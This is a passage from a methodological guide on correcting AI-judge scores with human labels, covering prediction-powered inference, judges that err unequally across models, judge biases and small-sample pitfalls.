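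The same method works with two AI judges, such as a small model that grades everything and a large one that grades a sample. This gives an unbiased estimate of the large model's score, so any bias in the large model remains.

When people label a random sample, the best split has a simple formula. For each human label, the judge should grade

√[ ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × (price of a human label / price of a judge grade) ]

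outputs. Suppose the budget is $3,200, a human label costs $16, as in *JudgmentBench*, and a judge grade costs 27 cents, as in *DRBench Pro*. The judge from the running example has a ρ² of 0.385, so it should grade about six outputs for each human label.

| Plan | Judge grades | Human labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Best split, ρ² = 0.2 | 723 | 188 | 220 |
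| Best split, ρ² = 0.385 | 1,105 | 181 | 267 |
| Best split, ρ² = 0.6 | 1,627 | 173 | 372 |
| 10,000 judge grades, ρ² = 0.385 | 10,000 | 31 | 51 |

With the best split of the budget between human labels and judge grades, the running example's judge raises the effective sample size by a third over spending everything on human labels. Grading 10,000 outputs with the judge would use up $2,700 and leave only 31 human labels, which is much worse than having no judge. If a judge grade cost 1.6 cents, roughly Sonnet's price per query in Divekar's test, the best split would be 195 human labels and about 4,900 judge grades, with an effective sample size of about 310.

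The formula also gives the highest price at which a judge is worth using. With a ρ² of 0.385, a judge grade must cost less than 12% of a human label, which is $1.94 at the lawyers' rate. With a ρ² of 0.1, close to the lowest value among the best translation metrics, it must cost less than 2.6%. That is 42 cents at the lawyers' rate, but a fifth of a cent if crowdworkers charge 8 cents a label.

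## Whether a judge errs equally on every model

Comparing raw scores and reusing error rates are valid only if the judge errs at the same rates on every model. Even a small difference in these rates can create a false difference between models' scores. Suppose models A and B both have a true score of 0.60, and the judge in the running example passes 90% of each model's correct outputs. It fails 70% of A's incorrect outputs but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are harder to spot.

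| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Expected raw score | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on A | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

With 10,000 grades per model, the raw gap of 0.04 is about six times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant in almost every test. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A divides the gap by J, which is 0.6, and enlarges it to 0.067. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the false result is just as significant after correction.

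Shared calibration divides the raw gap between two models by a positive number, which changes the gap's size but not its sign. It therefore can't correct a raw comparison that puts the wrong model ahead.

Fiedler derives the general formula. If an evaluator corrects one model's score with error rates measured on another, the corrected score is wrong by

[ θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity) ] / J.

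Here θ is the true score of the model being corrected, each difference is the judge's rate on that model minus the borrowed rate, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. For a model with a true score of 0.90 and a J of 0.6, a sensitivity 5 points lower than the borrowed one makes the corrected score 7.5 points too low. A specificity 5 points lower makes it only 0.8 points too high, because a strong model has few incorrect outputs.

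### Simulations and a real case

Fiedler simulated pairs of models whose true scores differ by 0.05. In one series, J varied but was always 0.05 higher on the second model. Intervals from shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and the bias was worse at low values. In another series, J was 0.30 on the first model and up to 0.60 on the second. When J differed most between the models, shared calibration had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, kept its coverage near 95% in the first series and remained comparatively stable in the second.

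The simulated judge's sensitivity and specificity were always equal, so the two terms in the formula partly cancelled. A judge that was more lenient toward one model would have distorted the results more.

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not the letter of its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. Shared calibration used only the labels on Qwen's outputs, as though Qwen were an existing product and Gemma a new challenger. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between the two models.

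The table gives Gemma's score minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
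| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to +0.060) |

In biology, shared calibration put the better model far behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges passed 98% to 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's, so measuring it on both models would have revealed the problem. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model, which used twice as many labels, avoided a significant result in the wrong direction, but the interval for Mistral Large ran from −0.64 to +0.53.

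The biology result may be partly due to the design of the test. Both judges passed the same share of Gemma's correct answers, which suggests that some of those answers came with reasoning that didn't lead to them. A judge that saw the final answer might have treated the two models more equally.

In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the gap right but made the gap about three times too large. Fiedler takes this as evidence that no method is trustworthy when J is so low, but chance is another likely reason. With J near zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels, and Gemma seems to have done unusually well on the questions that happened to be chosen for calibration, which were the same for both judges.

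Mathematics is the more worrying case, because the usual checks showed little sign of a problem. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and for both judges the interval for the difference in J between the models included zero. Shared calibration still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. With Gemma 4 as the judge, sensitivity was 4 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. That difference was too small to establish with 430 labels per model, but by the formula it accounts for most of the false lead.

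Fiedler also tested law and engineering. Across the four subjects and two judges, the intervals from raw scores and from shared calibration each missed the true difference in six of eight comparisons, and those from PPI++ missed it in one. In one of the exceptions, on the law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points, and its raw scores gave a gap of +0.025 when the true gap was +0.026. Even a very bad judge can therefore err equally on two models, but confirming this requires the answer key.

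These results come from one pair of small models and from judges much weaker than the best available in late 2026. They show that shared calibration can fail badly, but not how often it fails with a strong judge.

### Using another model's labels with PPI

PPI doesn't avoid the assumption. Suppose people have labelled only an old model's outputs, and the evaluator wants a new model's score. PPI would start from the old model's average human label and add λ times the difference between the judge's average grades on the new model and the old one. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, that difference is on average J times the true difference. The estimate is therefore unbiased only if λ is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen correction, as shown earlier. PPI normally chooses λ to reduce random error, because the calibration set already removes the bias. When the labels come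 from a different model, λ has to remove the bias, so Fiedler concludes that any estimator that shares calibration across models must enlarge errors by a factor of 1/J.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that pass/fail grades can identify the true ranking of models under mild assumptions, even with a weak judge. They also prove that these assumptions are not enough for grades with three or more levels. For example, a judge might give every model's outputs the right grade when humans grade them 1 or 3, but an average of 2.8 when humans grade them 2. A model whose outputs are half 1s and half 3s has a true average of 2.0 and gets 2.0 from the judge. A model with 90% 2s and 10% 1s has a true average of 1.9 but gets 2.62, so the judge wrongly ranks it above the first model.

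### Why the errors differ

#### Related models

The best-known cause of unequal errors is a judge's preference for its own outputs or those of related models. This preference is hard to measure because a judge from a strong family may rate related models highly simply because their answers are good. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's answers, collecting 9,312 judgments. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. It made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but it had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers.

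Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge the same answers. Counting a tie as half a win, Yi's answers won 49.7% of their comparisons when a Yi model judged them and 42.1% on average when the other families did. Each family scored 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher with its own judge. Adjusting for human preferences on 248 of the comparisons did not reduce this advantage.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Each judge gave its relatives' text roughly twice the average probability per word fragment that it gave other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so there was no style to recognise. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred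 their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding model names is therefore worthwhile, but judges may still favour text in a familiar style.

A judge may err for or against a model from its own family. In Fiedler's tests, the Gemma 4 judge did not overstate Gemma 3's performance relative to Qwen in any of the four subjects, and in biology understated it by 16 points.

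#### Length and style

If one model writes longer or more heavily formatted answers than another, a judge's preference about style will bias its verdicts on the two models differently. The direction of this bias can vary between judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added padding to the better of two answers. All five of the 2026 language models they tested penalized the padding, reversing at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padding. Newer judges may therefore underrate a wordy model that older judges overrated.

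The 2026 judges chose the better answer to factual questions 94% to 98% of the time. When the answers were padded or rewritten in an emotional tone, this fell to between 77% and 84%. Emotional tone also lowered the accuracy of typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of text. A typical one fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was written in such a tone. Part of the drop could be justified, because some rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues had no human judgments of the rewrites to check this.

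*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

#### Shared mistakes

A judge that shares a factual error with the evaluated model will pass the answers that rest on it. If shared errors account for one in ten of B's incorrect outputs, and the judge would otherwise have caught those outputs, its specificity on B falls from 0.70 to 0.60, which produces the false gap at the start of this section. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, even when they aren't grading their own outputs.

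Adding judges may not help much, because judges share many errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and the 2026 language models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95.

#### Models tuned to the judge

Developers who use a judge's scores to choose between versions of a model favor versions that the judge overrates. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of equal quality, and the judge's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.7 points on average, relative to the average version, even if nobody tried to exploit the judge. Training directly on the judge's scores could have a larger effect.

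Measuring this requires human labels before and after the tuning, and direct evidence is scarce. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the experiment behind one of the paper's claimed gains used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human labels. Such an experiment can't distinguish a better model from one that only gets higher scores from the judge.

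#### Ageing judges

Error rates measured on older models may not apply to newer ones. In the experiments described earlier, Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older models' answers to mathematics problems were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on newer models' answers. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Most judges were also less accurate on questions absent from their training, by as much as 10.2 points, so changing the test can affect accuracy as much as changing the models being judged.

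A judge that nobody retrains can also become less accurate as models improve, because better models make fewer obvious mistakes. Fiedler points out that the human labels can still be used after the judge is replaced, since the new judge can grade the same labelled outputs. But those outputs still come from the old models.

### Modelling the biases directly

Instead of collecting labels for each model, an evaluator can try to estimate the judge's biases and remove them. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extend the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose. In their version, the log-odds that a judge prefers model A to model B are

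(strength of A − strength of B) + position effect + (affinity for A − affinity for B) + length effect.

Affinity is the judge's extra preference for a particular model. A second formula, for scores on a scale, includes each prompt's difficulty and each judge's severity. Both kinds of data contribute to one estimate of each model's strength.

Katoch and colleagues fitted this to the 2023 MT-Bench data, with GPT-4 as the judge. The estimated affinity for models from GPT-4's own family was 0.411, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 60%. They give no interval for this estimate. Longer answers also had an advantage. Position mattered because the data were unbalanced, with Claude v1 appearing second far more often than first and LLaMA-13B appearing mostly first. Under that imbalance, a preference for one position favours some models over others. An evaluator can prevent this by showing every pair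 in both orders. The corrected ranking reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models.

The estimate of affinity is hard to trust. A judge's votes depend on the sum of a model's strength and the judge's affinity for it, so we can't tell from one judge's votes whether it overrates related models or those models are better. Separating the two requires human votes or judges from other families. Katoch and colleagues also report that the correction raised the models affiliated with the judge's provider the most, although removing favouritism should have lowered them.

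Length raises a similar problem, because people sometimes prefer a longer answer for its extra content, and a correction that removes the whole effect of length will underrate such answers. This kind of correction also covers only the biases that someone has thought to include, whereas PPI measures the total error. It can help explain why a judge errs, but human labels are still needed to show that the corrected scores are right.

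### Calibrating on past models

Another approach allows the judge's bias to vary between models and uses its past variation to set the width of the interval. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) develops this approach for cases where the new model has no human labels. Its test on AI models uses data and a judge from Arena.

Their central assumption, task exchangeability, is that each model's evaluation can be treated as a draw from the same population. Formally, shuffling the past models and the new one, together with their human data, must not change their joint probability distribution. The judge's bias may differ from model to model, but it must be no more likely to be extreme for the new model than for any other.

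The simplest version of the method takes three steps.

1. For each past model, subtract the judge's score from the human score.
2. Sort these gaps and discard the most extreme ones at each end.
3. Add the lowest and highest remaining gaps to the new model's judge score to get the two ends of the interval.

With 39 past models, a 90% interval runs from the second-lowest gap to the second-highest. The new model's gap is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined order, and four of those places (10%) lie outside the interval. A 95% interval needs at least 39 past models, because with fewer, even the range from the lowest gap to the highest covers less than 95%. If the judge has underrated most past models, the whole interval moves up, so the method corrects a shared bias as well as allowing for variation between models.

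This version predicts the score that a human sample of the usual size would give. To cover the true score itself, Tan and Zrnic also allow for random error in each past gap and in the new judge score, which widens the interval.

A test of the method used 280,737 Chatbot Arena contests and a judge that Arena had trained on human votes. Each of 73 models was treated in turn as the new one. Ordinary 90% intervals around the judge's win rates contained the human win rate for only 19% of the models. The wider version of the method's intervals contained it for all 73, with a median width of 0.067, about the width that 600 human votes would give. The simpler version contained it for 91.8% of the models, with a median width of 0.032.

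The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the "past" models for each evaluation were all the others, including some released later. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method predicts a new generation of models from older ones. Tan and Zrnic did predict forward in time with survey data, using a model's errors in simulating American voters in 2016 to correct its simulations for 2020. Intervals designed to contain the real average 85% of the time did so in 97% of cases, but they were typically 30 points wide on a 100-point scale.

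The guarantee also applies to a model drawn at random from the population, not to each model. A 90% interval could contain the true score for nearly all ordinary models and miss it for most of those unlike earlier ones. Tan and Zrnic prove that coverage falls by no more than a measure of how far the tasks are from exchangeable, and their method lets the evaluator give more weight to similar past models. The evaluator can't calculate that measure for a new model without knowing how the judge errs on it.

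Arena's own use of such a judge is a better test over time. In July 2026, Arena began to publish AutoEval scores, which its judge produces before enough people have voted on a new model. Arena trained the judge on votes up to the end of April 2026 and checked it on models released afterwards. Its ranking correlated above 0.98 with the one from human votes. AutoEval chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their ratings differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. On a chess-style scale, a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 51.4% for the higher-rated model.

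This is good evidence that a judge can treat new models almost equally, at least for a few months. However, the judge had learned from millions of human votes, and few evaluators have a comparable supply of labels. Arena also says the judge must keep up with changing preferences and improving models.

### What to check before sharing calibration

Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero rules out shared calibration, but one that includes zero doesn't justify it.

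Comparing J alone can also miss the most harmful case. Suppose the judge is more lenient toward B than toward A, with a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.65 instead of 0.70. J is 0.60 for both, yet correcting B's score with A's rates makes it 0.05/0.6, or 8.3 points, too high. Mistral Large was similarly lenient toward Gemma on Fiedler's engineering questions. Its specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers and its sensitivity 5.5 points higher, but the interval for the difference in J included zero. Shared calibration gave a gap of +0.208 when the true gap was +0.012. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately and put both differences into the formula for the error.

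In the running example, this check would take about 3,300 human labels on each model to show that unequal errors shift the corrected gap by less than 3 points either way. Measuring the gap to the same precision with human labels alone would take about 2,050. A single close comparison therefore needs fewer labels if calibration is not shared. Sharing saves labels only if the evaluator can reuse the check for many later models, and it then depends on those models resembling the ones checked.

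A record of the judge's bias on past models helps to decide when that is reasonable. If the bias has varied between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, it will typically differ by about 2.8 points between two new models, and unequal bias is an unlikely explanation for a raw gap only if the gap exceeds about 5.5 points. The record should cover the same kind of task, since Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that several earlier studies of judges' confidence did not test whether a correction fitted on one task transfers to another.

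Fresh human labels are needed most when the new model belongs to the judge's family, writes in a noticeably different style, was tuned on the judge's scores, or is much stronger than the models in the record.

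## Whether correction works with few human labels

A new model needs fresh human labels, and an evaluator may be able to afford only 20 or 50 of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but their proof is for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out when PPI++ gives a less precise estimate than a small set of human labels alone.

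### What goes wrong in small samples

PPI++ sets the judge's weight, λ, from the covariance between judge grades and human labels, which it can estimate only from the labelled outputs. Error in λ adds variance to the corrected score. In the running example, the best λ is 0.64, and an estimate from 20 labels is typically off by about 0.21. If the same judge grades a model with a true score of 0.95, the best λ is 0.25 and the typical error is 0.31, which is larger than λ itself.

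The usual version of PPI++ estimates λ and the score from the same labels, which causes the small bias mentioned earlier. From the exact formula that Mani and colleagues derive, the bias for pass/fail grades is

best λ × (2 × judge's pass rate − 1) / n.

In the running example with 20 labels, this makes the score about 1 percentage point too high. The standard error of the human average is 11 points, so the bias does little harm.

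The confidence intervals are a bigger problem because they are too narrow. The standard formula treats the estimated λ as a known constant, even though λ was chosen to minimize the calculated variance in the same sample. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance is always lower than the variance calculated for human labels alone, even if the judge grades at random. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. For an average of 20 normally distributed values, it should be 2.09.

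In one test, predictions from AlphaFold, an AI model of protein structure, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the usual PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals computed from the labels alone.

Splitting the labels avoids the double use. The evaluator estimates λ on one half, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This split-sample estimate is unbiased at every sample size, and on the AlphaFold data its confidence intervals covered the true value about as often as those from human labels alone. But each λ is noisier because it comes from half as many labels. The one-sample version tended to give more accurate scores in these tests, although its intervals were too narrow.

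### How good the judge has to be

The result is simplest when grades and labels follow a normal distribution and judge grades are unlimited. Let m be n for one-sample estimation and n/2 for split-sample estimation. Then

variance of PPI++ / variance of human labels alone = [m − (m − 2)ρ²] / (m − 1).

This ratio is below 1 only if the correlation ρ, ignoring its sign, is greater than 1/√(m − 2).

| Human labels | Correlation needed, one-sample | Correlation needed, split-sample | Extra variance from a useless judge |
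|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 5% (one-sample) or 11% (split) |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2% or 4% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.5% or 1% |

Many judges would pass this test. The running example's correlation of 0.62 is well above every threshold in the table. The automatic translation metrics in an earlier section would have had difficulty passing it, because their correlation with human scores averaged only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems. With 20 labels and split-sample estimation, using such a metric would have made the comparison less precise.

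Correction can require more labels on real data than the formula predicts. At a correlation of 0.81, the formula predicts gains starting at 4 labels with one-sample estimation and 8 with split-sample estimation. On the AlphaFold data, the gains started at about 10 and 20 labels, respectively.

Mani and colleagues also give an exact result for split-sample PPI++ that holds for almost any distribution:

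n × variance = Var(H)(1 − ρ²) + (mean squared error of the estimated covariance) / Var(G) + a correction for the dependence between the halves.

The first term is the large-sample result, and the others shrink as the number of labels grows. PPI++ does worse than human labels alone if the error in the estimated covariance is typically larger than the covariance itself.

For the judge in the running example, the exact formula gives these equivalent numbers of human labels:

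| True score θ | 20 labels are worth | 50 labels are worth | 200 labels are worth | Large-sample saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 28 | 76 | 320 | 1.63 |
| 0.90 | 17 | 54 | 250 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 47 | 222 | 1.18 |
| 0.99 | 13 | 41 | 195 | 1.04 |

Correction works well even with 20 labels for the model scoring 0.60, but for the stronger models it gives a less precise estimate than the 20 labels alone. The rule for normal data doesn't predict this loss. At a true score of 0.95, the correlation is 0.39, above the rule's threshold of 0.35 for 20 labels, yet the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from 15 labels without the judge.

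An evaluator can do this calculation before collecting any labels, but must guess the judge's quality. Mani and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for the judge's pass rate and for how often its passes and fails are correct. In their illustration, PPI++ was the best method across the whole range with 50 labels, but no single method was with 20. They warn that 20 labels are too few to establish the judge's quality, so their formula can't identify the best method without an assumed range.

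### A more cautious weight

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found the same weakness in real evaluations. They used more than 50,000 answers that people had marked as refusals or not, all from publicly available language models. For each model they repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 outputs with automatic labels only, then estimated how often the model refused.

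Compared with using human labels alone, PPI++ reduced the typical error by roughly 30% on some models and increased it by up to 20% on others. A 20% increase in error has the same effect as losing about three in ten human labels.

Eyre and Madras explain this by treating λ as the slope of a regression line that predicts human labels from judge grades. With plentiful judge grades, this slope is Cov(G, H)/Var(G), as before. When the judge gives nearly every output the same grade, Var(G) is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the covariance. The best λ was similar in the two cases they compare, but Var(G) was twice as large in the case where PPI++ succeeded as in the case where it failed.

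The proposed remedy is ridge regression, which adds a positive constant to the denominator of λ and so pulls λ toward zero. If the estimated covariance is 0.08 and Var(G) is 0.10, the ordinary λ is 0.80. Adding 0.05 to the denominator reduces it to 0.53. Cross-validation selects the constant by testing each candidate on labels left out of the fit. A second method fits an S-shaped curve, which suits pass/fail labels better than a straight line.

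Both alternatives were 10% better than human labels alone where PPI++ was 20% worse. The relative gains were largest at about 20 labels, and ridge regression gave nearly the same results as PPI++ in larger samples. These findings are experimental, and neither method guarantees an improvement with few labels.

The comparison may also overstate the danger for users of the ppi_py package. Eyre and Madras let λ take any value, whereas the package keeps it between 0 and 1 and uses a slightly smaller estimate of the covariance. They acknowledge that both of the package's choices may help in small samples.

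### Tests with guarantees in small samples

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, propose R-AutoEval+, a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each labelled output that the failure rate is below the limit:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 − stake × (result − limit)].

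With human labels alone, the result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the limit is 35% and the stake is 0.5, a good output multiplies the wealth by 1.175 and a failure multiplies it by 0.675. When the true failure rate is exactly 35%, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. The gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, and the evaluator approves the model only if the gambler does. A model with a true failure rate of 25% would need about 130 human labels on average to be approved.

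This guarantee doesn't use the normal approximation, so it holds at every sample size. The labels still have to be a random sample.

R-AutoEval+ brings in the judge by replacing each human result with a PPI-corrected one. It runs ten values of λ from 0 to 1 in parallel and shifts weight toward those whose bets have gained most. Every stake and weight depends only on earlier outputs, so no label influences the weight applied to itself.

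Park and colleagues also prove that, if the permitted risk of wrongly approving a model is low enough, their test needs no more labels on average than the same test with human labels alone or with plain PPI. The ten λ values start with equal shares of the money, so the total could be as little as a tenth of what the best λ would have earned alone. At a 5% risk, the best λ alone might have to reach $200 before the total reaches $20, which could take about 77% more labels. At a 0.1% risk, the increase could be about 33%. The test's efficiency is therefore less assured in small samples than its reliability.

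R-AutoEval+ did well in experiments at ordinary risk levels. One task was to find the smallest compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that lost at most 10% in performance on trivia questions. With 100 to 300 human-labelled questions and a 10% risk, R-AutoEval+ found smaller versions than either alternative when the judge was accurate, and it matched the test that used human labels alone when the judge was poor.

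Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, offer a different safeguard, which works with almost any existing test. The evaluator runs the test three times:

1. on the human labels alone, with a false-positive limit of, say, 5%;
2. on the human labels alone, with a looser limit of, say, 7%;
3. on the human labels and judge grades pooled together, with a limit of 5%.

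The evaluator reports a difference if run 1 finds one, or if runs 2 and 3 both do. If the original test is sound, the false-positive rate can't exceed 7%, however bad the judge is. Power is at least that of run 1, because a positive result in run 1 is enough on its own.

The possible gain is small, because power also can't exceed that of run 2. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 prompts and A's true win rate is 0.60. A one-sided test for a win rate above 0.50 has a power of about 64% with a 5% limit on false positives and 70% with a 7% limit. Even a perfect judge could add only 6 percentage points, and an evaluator who accepts 7% false positives could get the same power without a judge. The advantage of a good judge is fewer false positives, since the rate falls toward 5% as its grades improve. Bashari and colleagues call the extra 2 points in the false positive limit an "admission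 cost".

### Arawjo's adjustment and minimum sample

Arawjo keeps PPI++ but changes how it sets λ. Pulling λ toward a fixed value worked badly in simulations. With a target of 1, poor judges made the results worse than human labels alone, and with a target of 0, the method wasted good judges. Arawjo therefore lets the labels choose the target, τ:

λ = w × (estimated λ) + (1 − w) × τ, where w = n/(n + 20).

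To find the target τ, the method draws 800 new samples from the labelled outputs, with repeats allowed, and estimates λ on each. τ is the share of these estimates that are at least 0.5. Suppose 20 labels give an estimate of 0.70 for λ, and 90% of the resamples give at least 0.5. The weight on the original estimate, w, is then 0.5, and λ becomes 0.80. With 200 labels, w is 0.91 and the target has little effect.

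The method also adds the uncertainty in λ to the standard error, which widens the interval. In Arawjo's tests on randomly chosen labels, its intervals were narrower than those from split-sample estimation, but its false-positive rate was slightly further from 5%. With a very good judge, it can have a few percentage points less power than ordinary PPI++.

The support for this adjustment comes from simulation, not proof. In the simulations described earlier, each of the nine corrected tests had an average false-positive rate between 4.4% and 5.3%. In its worst setting, each test had a rate between 10% and 12.5%, which is only slightly more than chance would produce across 2,046 settings with 200 trials each.

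Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or version compared. With 30 labels, 300 judged items and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge's scores are worth only about 17 extra human labels.

### Perfect agreement

A small calibration set can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge and the human labels agree on every output in the set, the measured judge bias is zero and so is its estimated uncertainty. The corrected interval is then as narrow as the raw one.

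Suppose a model's true score is 0.90 and the judge passes every correct output but also a fifth of the incorrect ones. The judge agrees with people 98% of the time, and the expected raw score is 0.92. A sample of 30 human labels will show perfect agreement about 55% of the time. When it does, the corrected interval with 10,000 judge grades would run from about 0.915 to 0.925, well above the true score.

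Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to each condition's calibration set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. The measured bias stays at zero, but the differences now have some variance. In this example, plain PPI's interval would widen to about 0.83–1.00, which contains the true score. At the time of writing, evalstats did not make this adjustment automatically, and Arawjo asks researchers to disclose the adjustment if they make it.

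On rating scales, the imaginary errors are one step up and one step down, which offers little protection when the scale is fine. With whole-number scores from 0 to 100, the two outputs would add a standard error of less than 0.05 points, but a judge that rarely errs might be off by 50 points when it does.

### Rare failures

When failures are rare, even 200 labels can be a small sample. In the power-seeking evaluation described earlier, 200 randomly chosen runs would have contained about three of the 40 confirmed cases, and the evaluator would have had only those three from which to estimate how often the judge catches power-seeking.

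With the running example's judge, split-sample PPI++ starts to improve on human labels alone at about 34 labels for a true score of 0.90, 70 for 0.95 and 325 for 0.99. In each case the labels contain between three and four failures on average. For pass/fail grades, a minimum number of failures would therefore be a better guide than a minimum number of labels. A sample of 30 labels from a model scoring 0.95 contains no failures about 21% of the time.

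If a sample contains no failures, the human labels are all the same, so their covariance with the judge's grades is zero. PPI++ then sets λ to zero and gives a score of exactly 1 with a standard error of zero. For a model that fails 1% of the time, about 13% of 200-label samples contain no failures. Plain PPI avoids this false certainty, but with this judge its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for human labels alone.

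An exact confidence interval for the human labels is safer here. If people find no failures in 200 random outputs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

The judge can still help people find failures. In this example it marks about 11% of the model's outputs as failures, and those contain 70% of the real failures. Labelling 200 of them would turn up about 13 real failures, compared with about 2 in a random sample of 200. To estimate the overall failure rate, people would also have to label some of the outputs the judge passes, because those contain the other 30% of real failures, and the evaluator would have to weight the two groups by their true sizes.

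## Whether the human labels are a random sample and a sound standard

Every correction assumes that people labelled a random sample of the outputs being scored and that their labels are right. If either assumption is false, the corrected score is biased, and more labels do not remove the bias.

### Labels from a non-random sample

People often label whatever reaches them. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, note that a deployed system's conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. The table shows what plain PPI would then report, on average, for the model in the running example, whose true score is 0.60 and raw score 0.66:

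| Outputs that people label | Measured judge bias | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | +0.06 | 0.60 |
| Incorrect outputs twice as often as correct ones, because users complain about them | +0.13 | 0.53 |
| Only easy outputs, on which the judge makes no mistakes | 0 | 0.66 |
| Only outputs that the judge fails | −0.18 | 0.84 |

In the last row, people see the judge's wrongful fails but none of its wrongful passes, so they conclude that the judge is too harsh. The correction then moves the score 18 points in the wrong direction.

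Uneven sampling does no harm if the evaluator knows each output's chance of being labelled and weights each label by the inverse of that chance. Suppose people label 5% of the 3,400 outputs that the judge fails and 1% of the 6,600 that it passes. On average, they find 30 wrongful fails among 170 labels and 12 wrongful passes among 66. Without weights, the judge again looks too harsh, and the corrected score is 0.74. Weighting counts each label in the first group as 20 outputs and each in the second as 100. The judge's errors then come to 600 wrongful fails and 1,200 wrongful passes in 10,000 outputs, which gives the right bias of 0.06. Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used this weighted form of PPI under the name "difference estimator".

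Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being labelled. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) deals with an extreme case, in which there are no negative labels. If people record only the outputs they approve, the labels can be used to estimate how often the judge passes correct outputs, but not how often it passes incorrect ones. If the judge passes 90% of correct outputs, a raw score of 0.66 is then compatible with any true score from 0 to 0.73.

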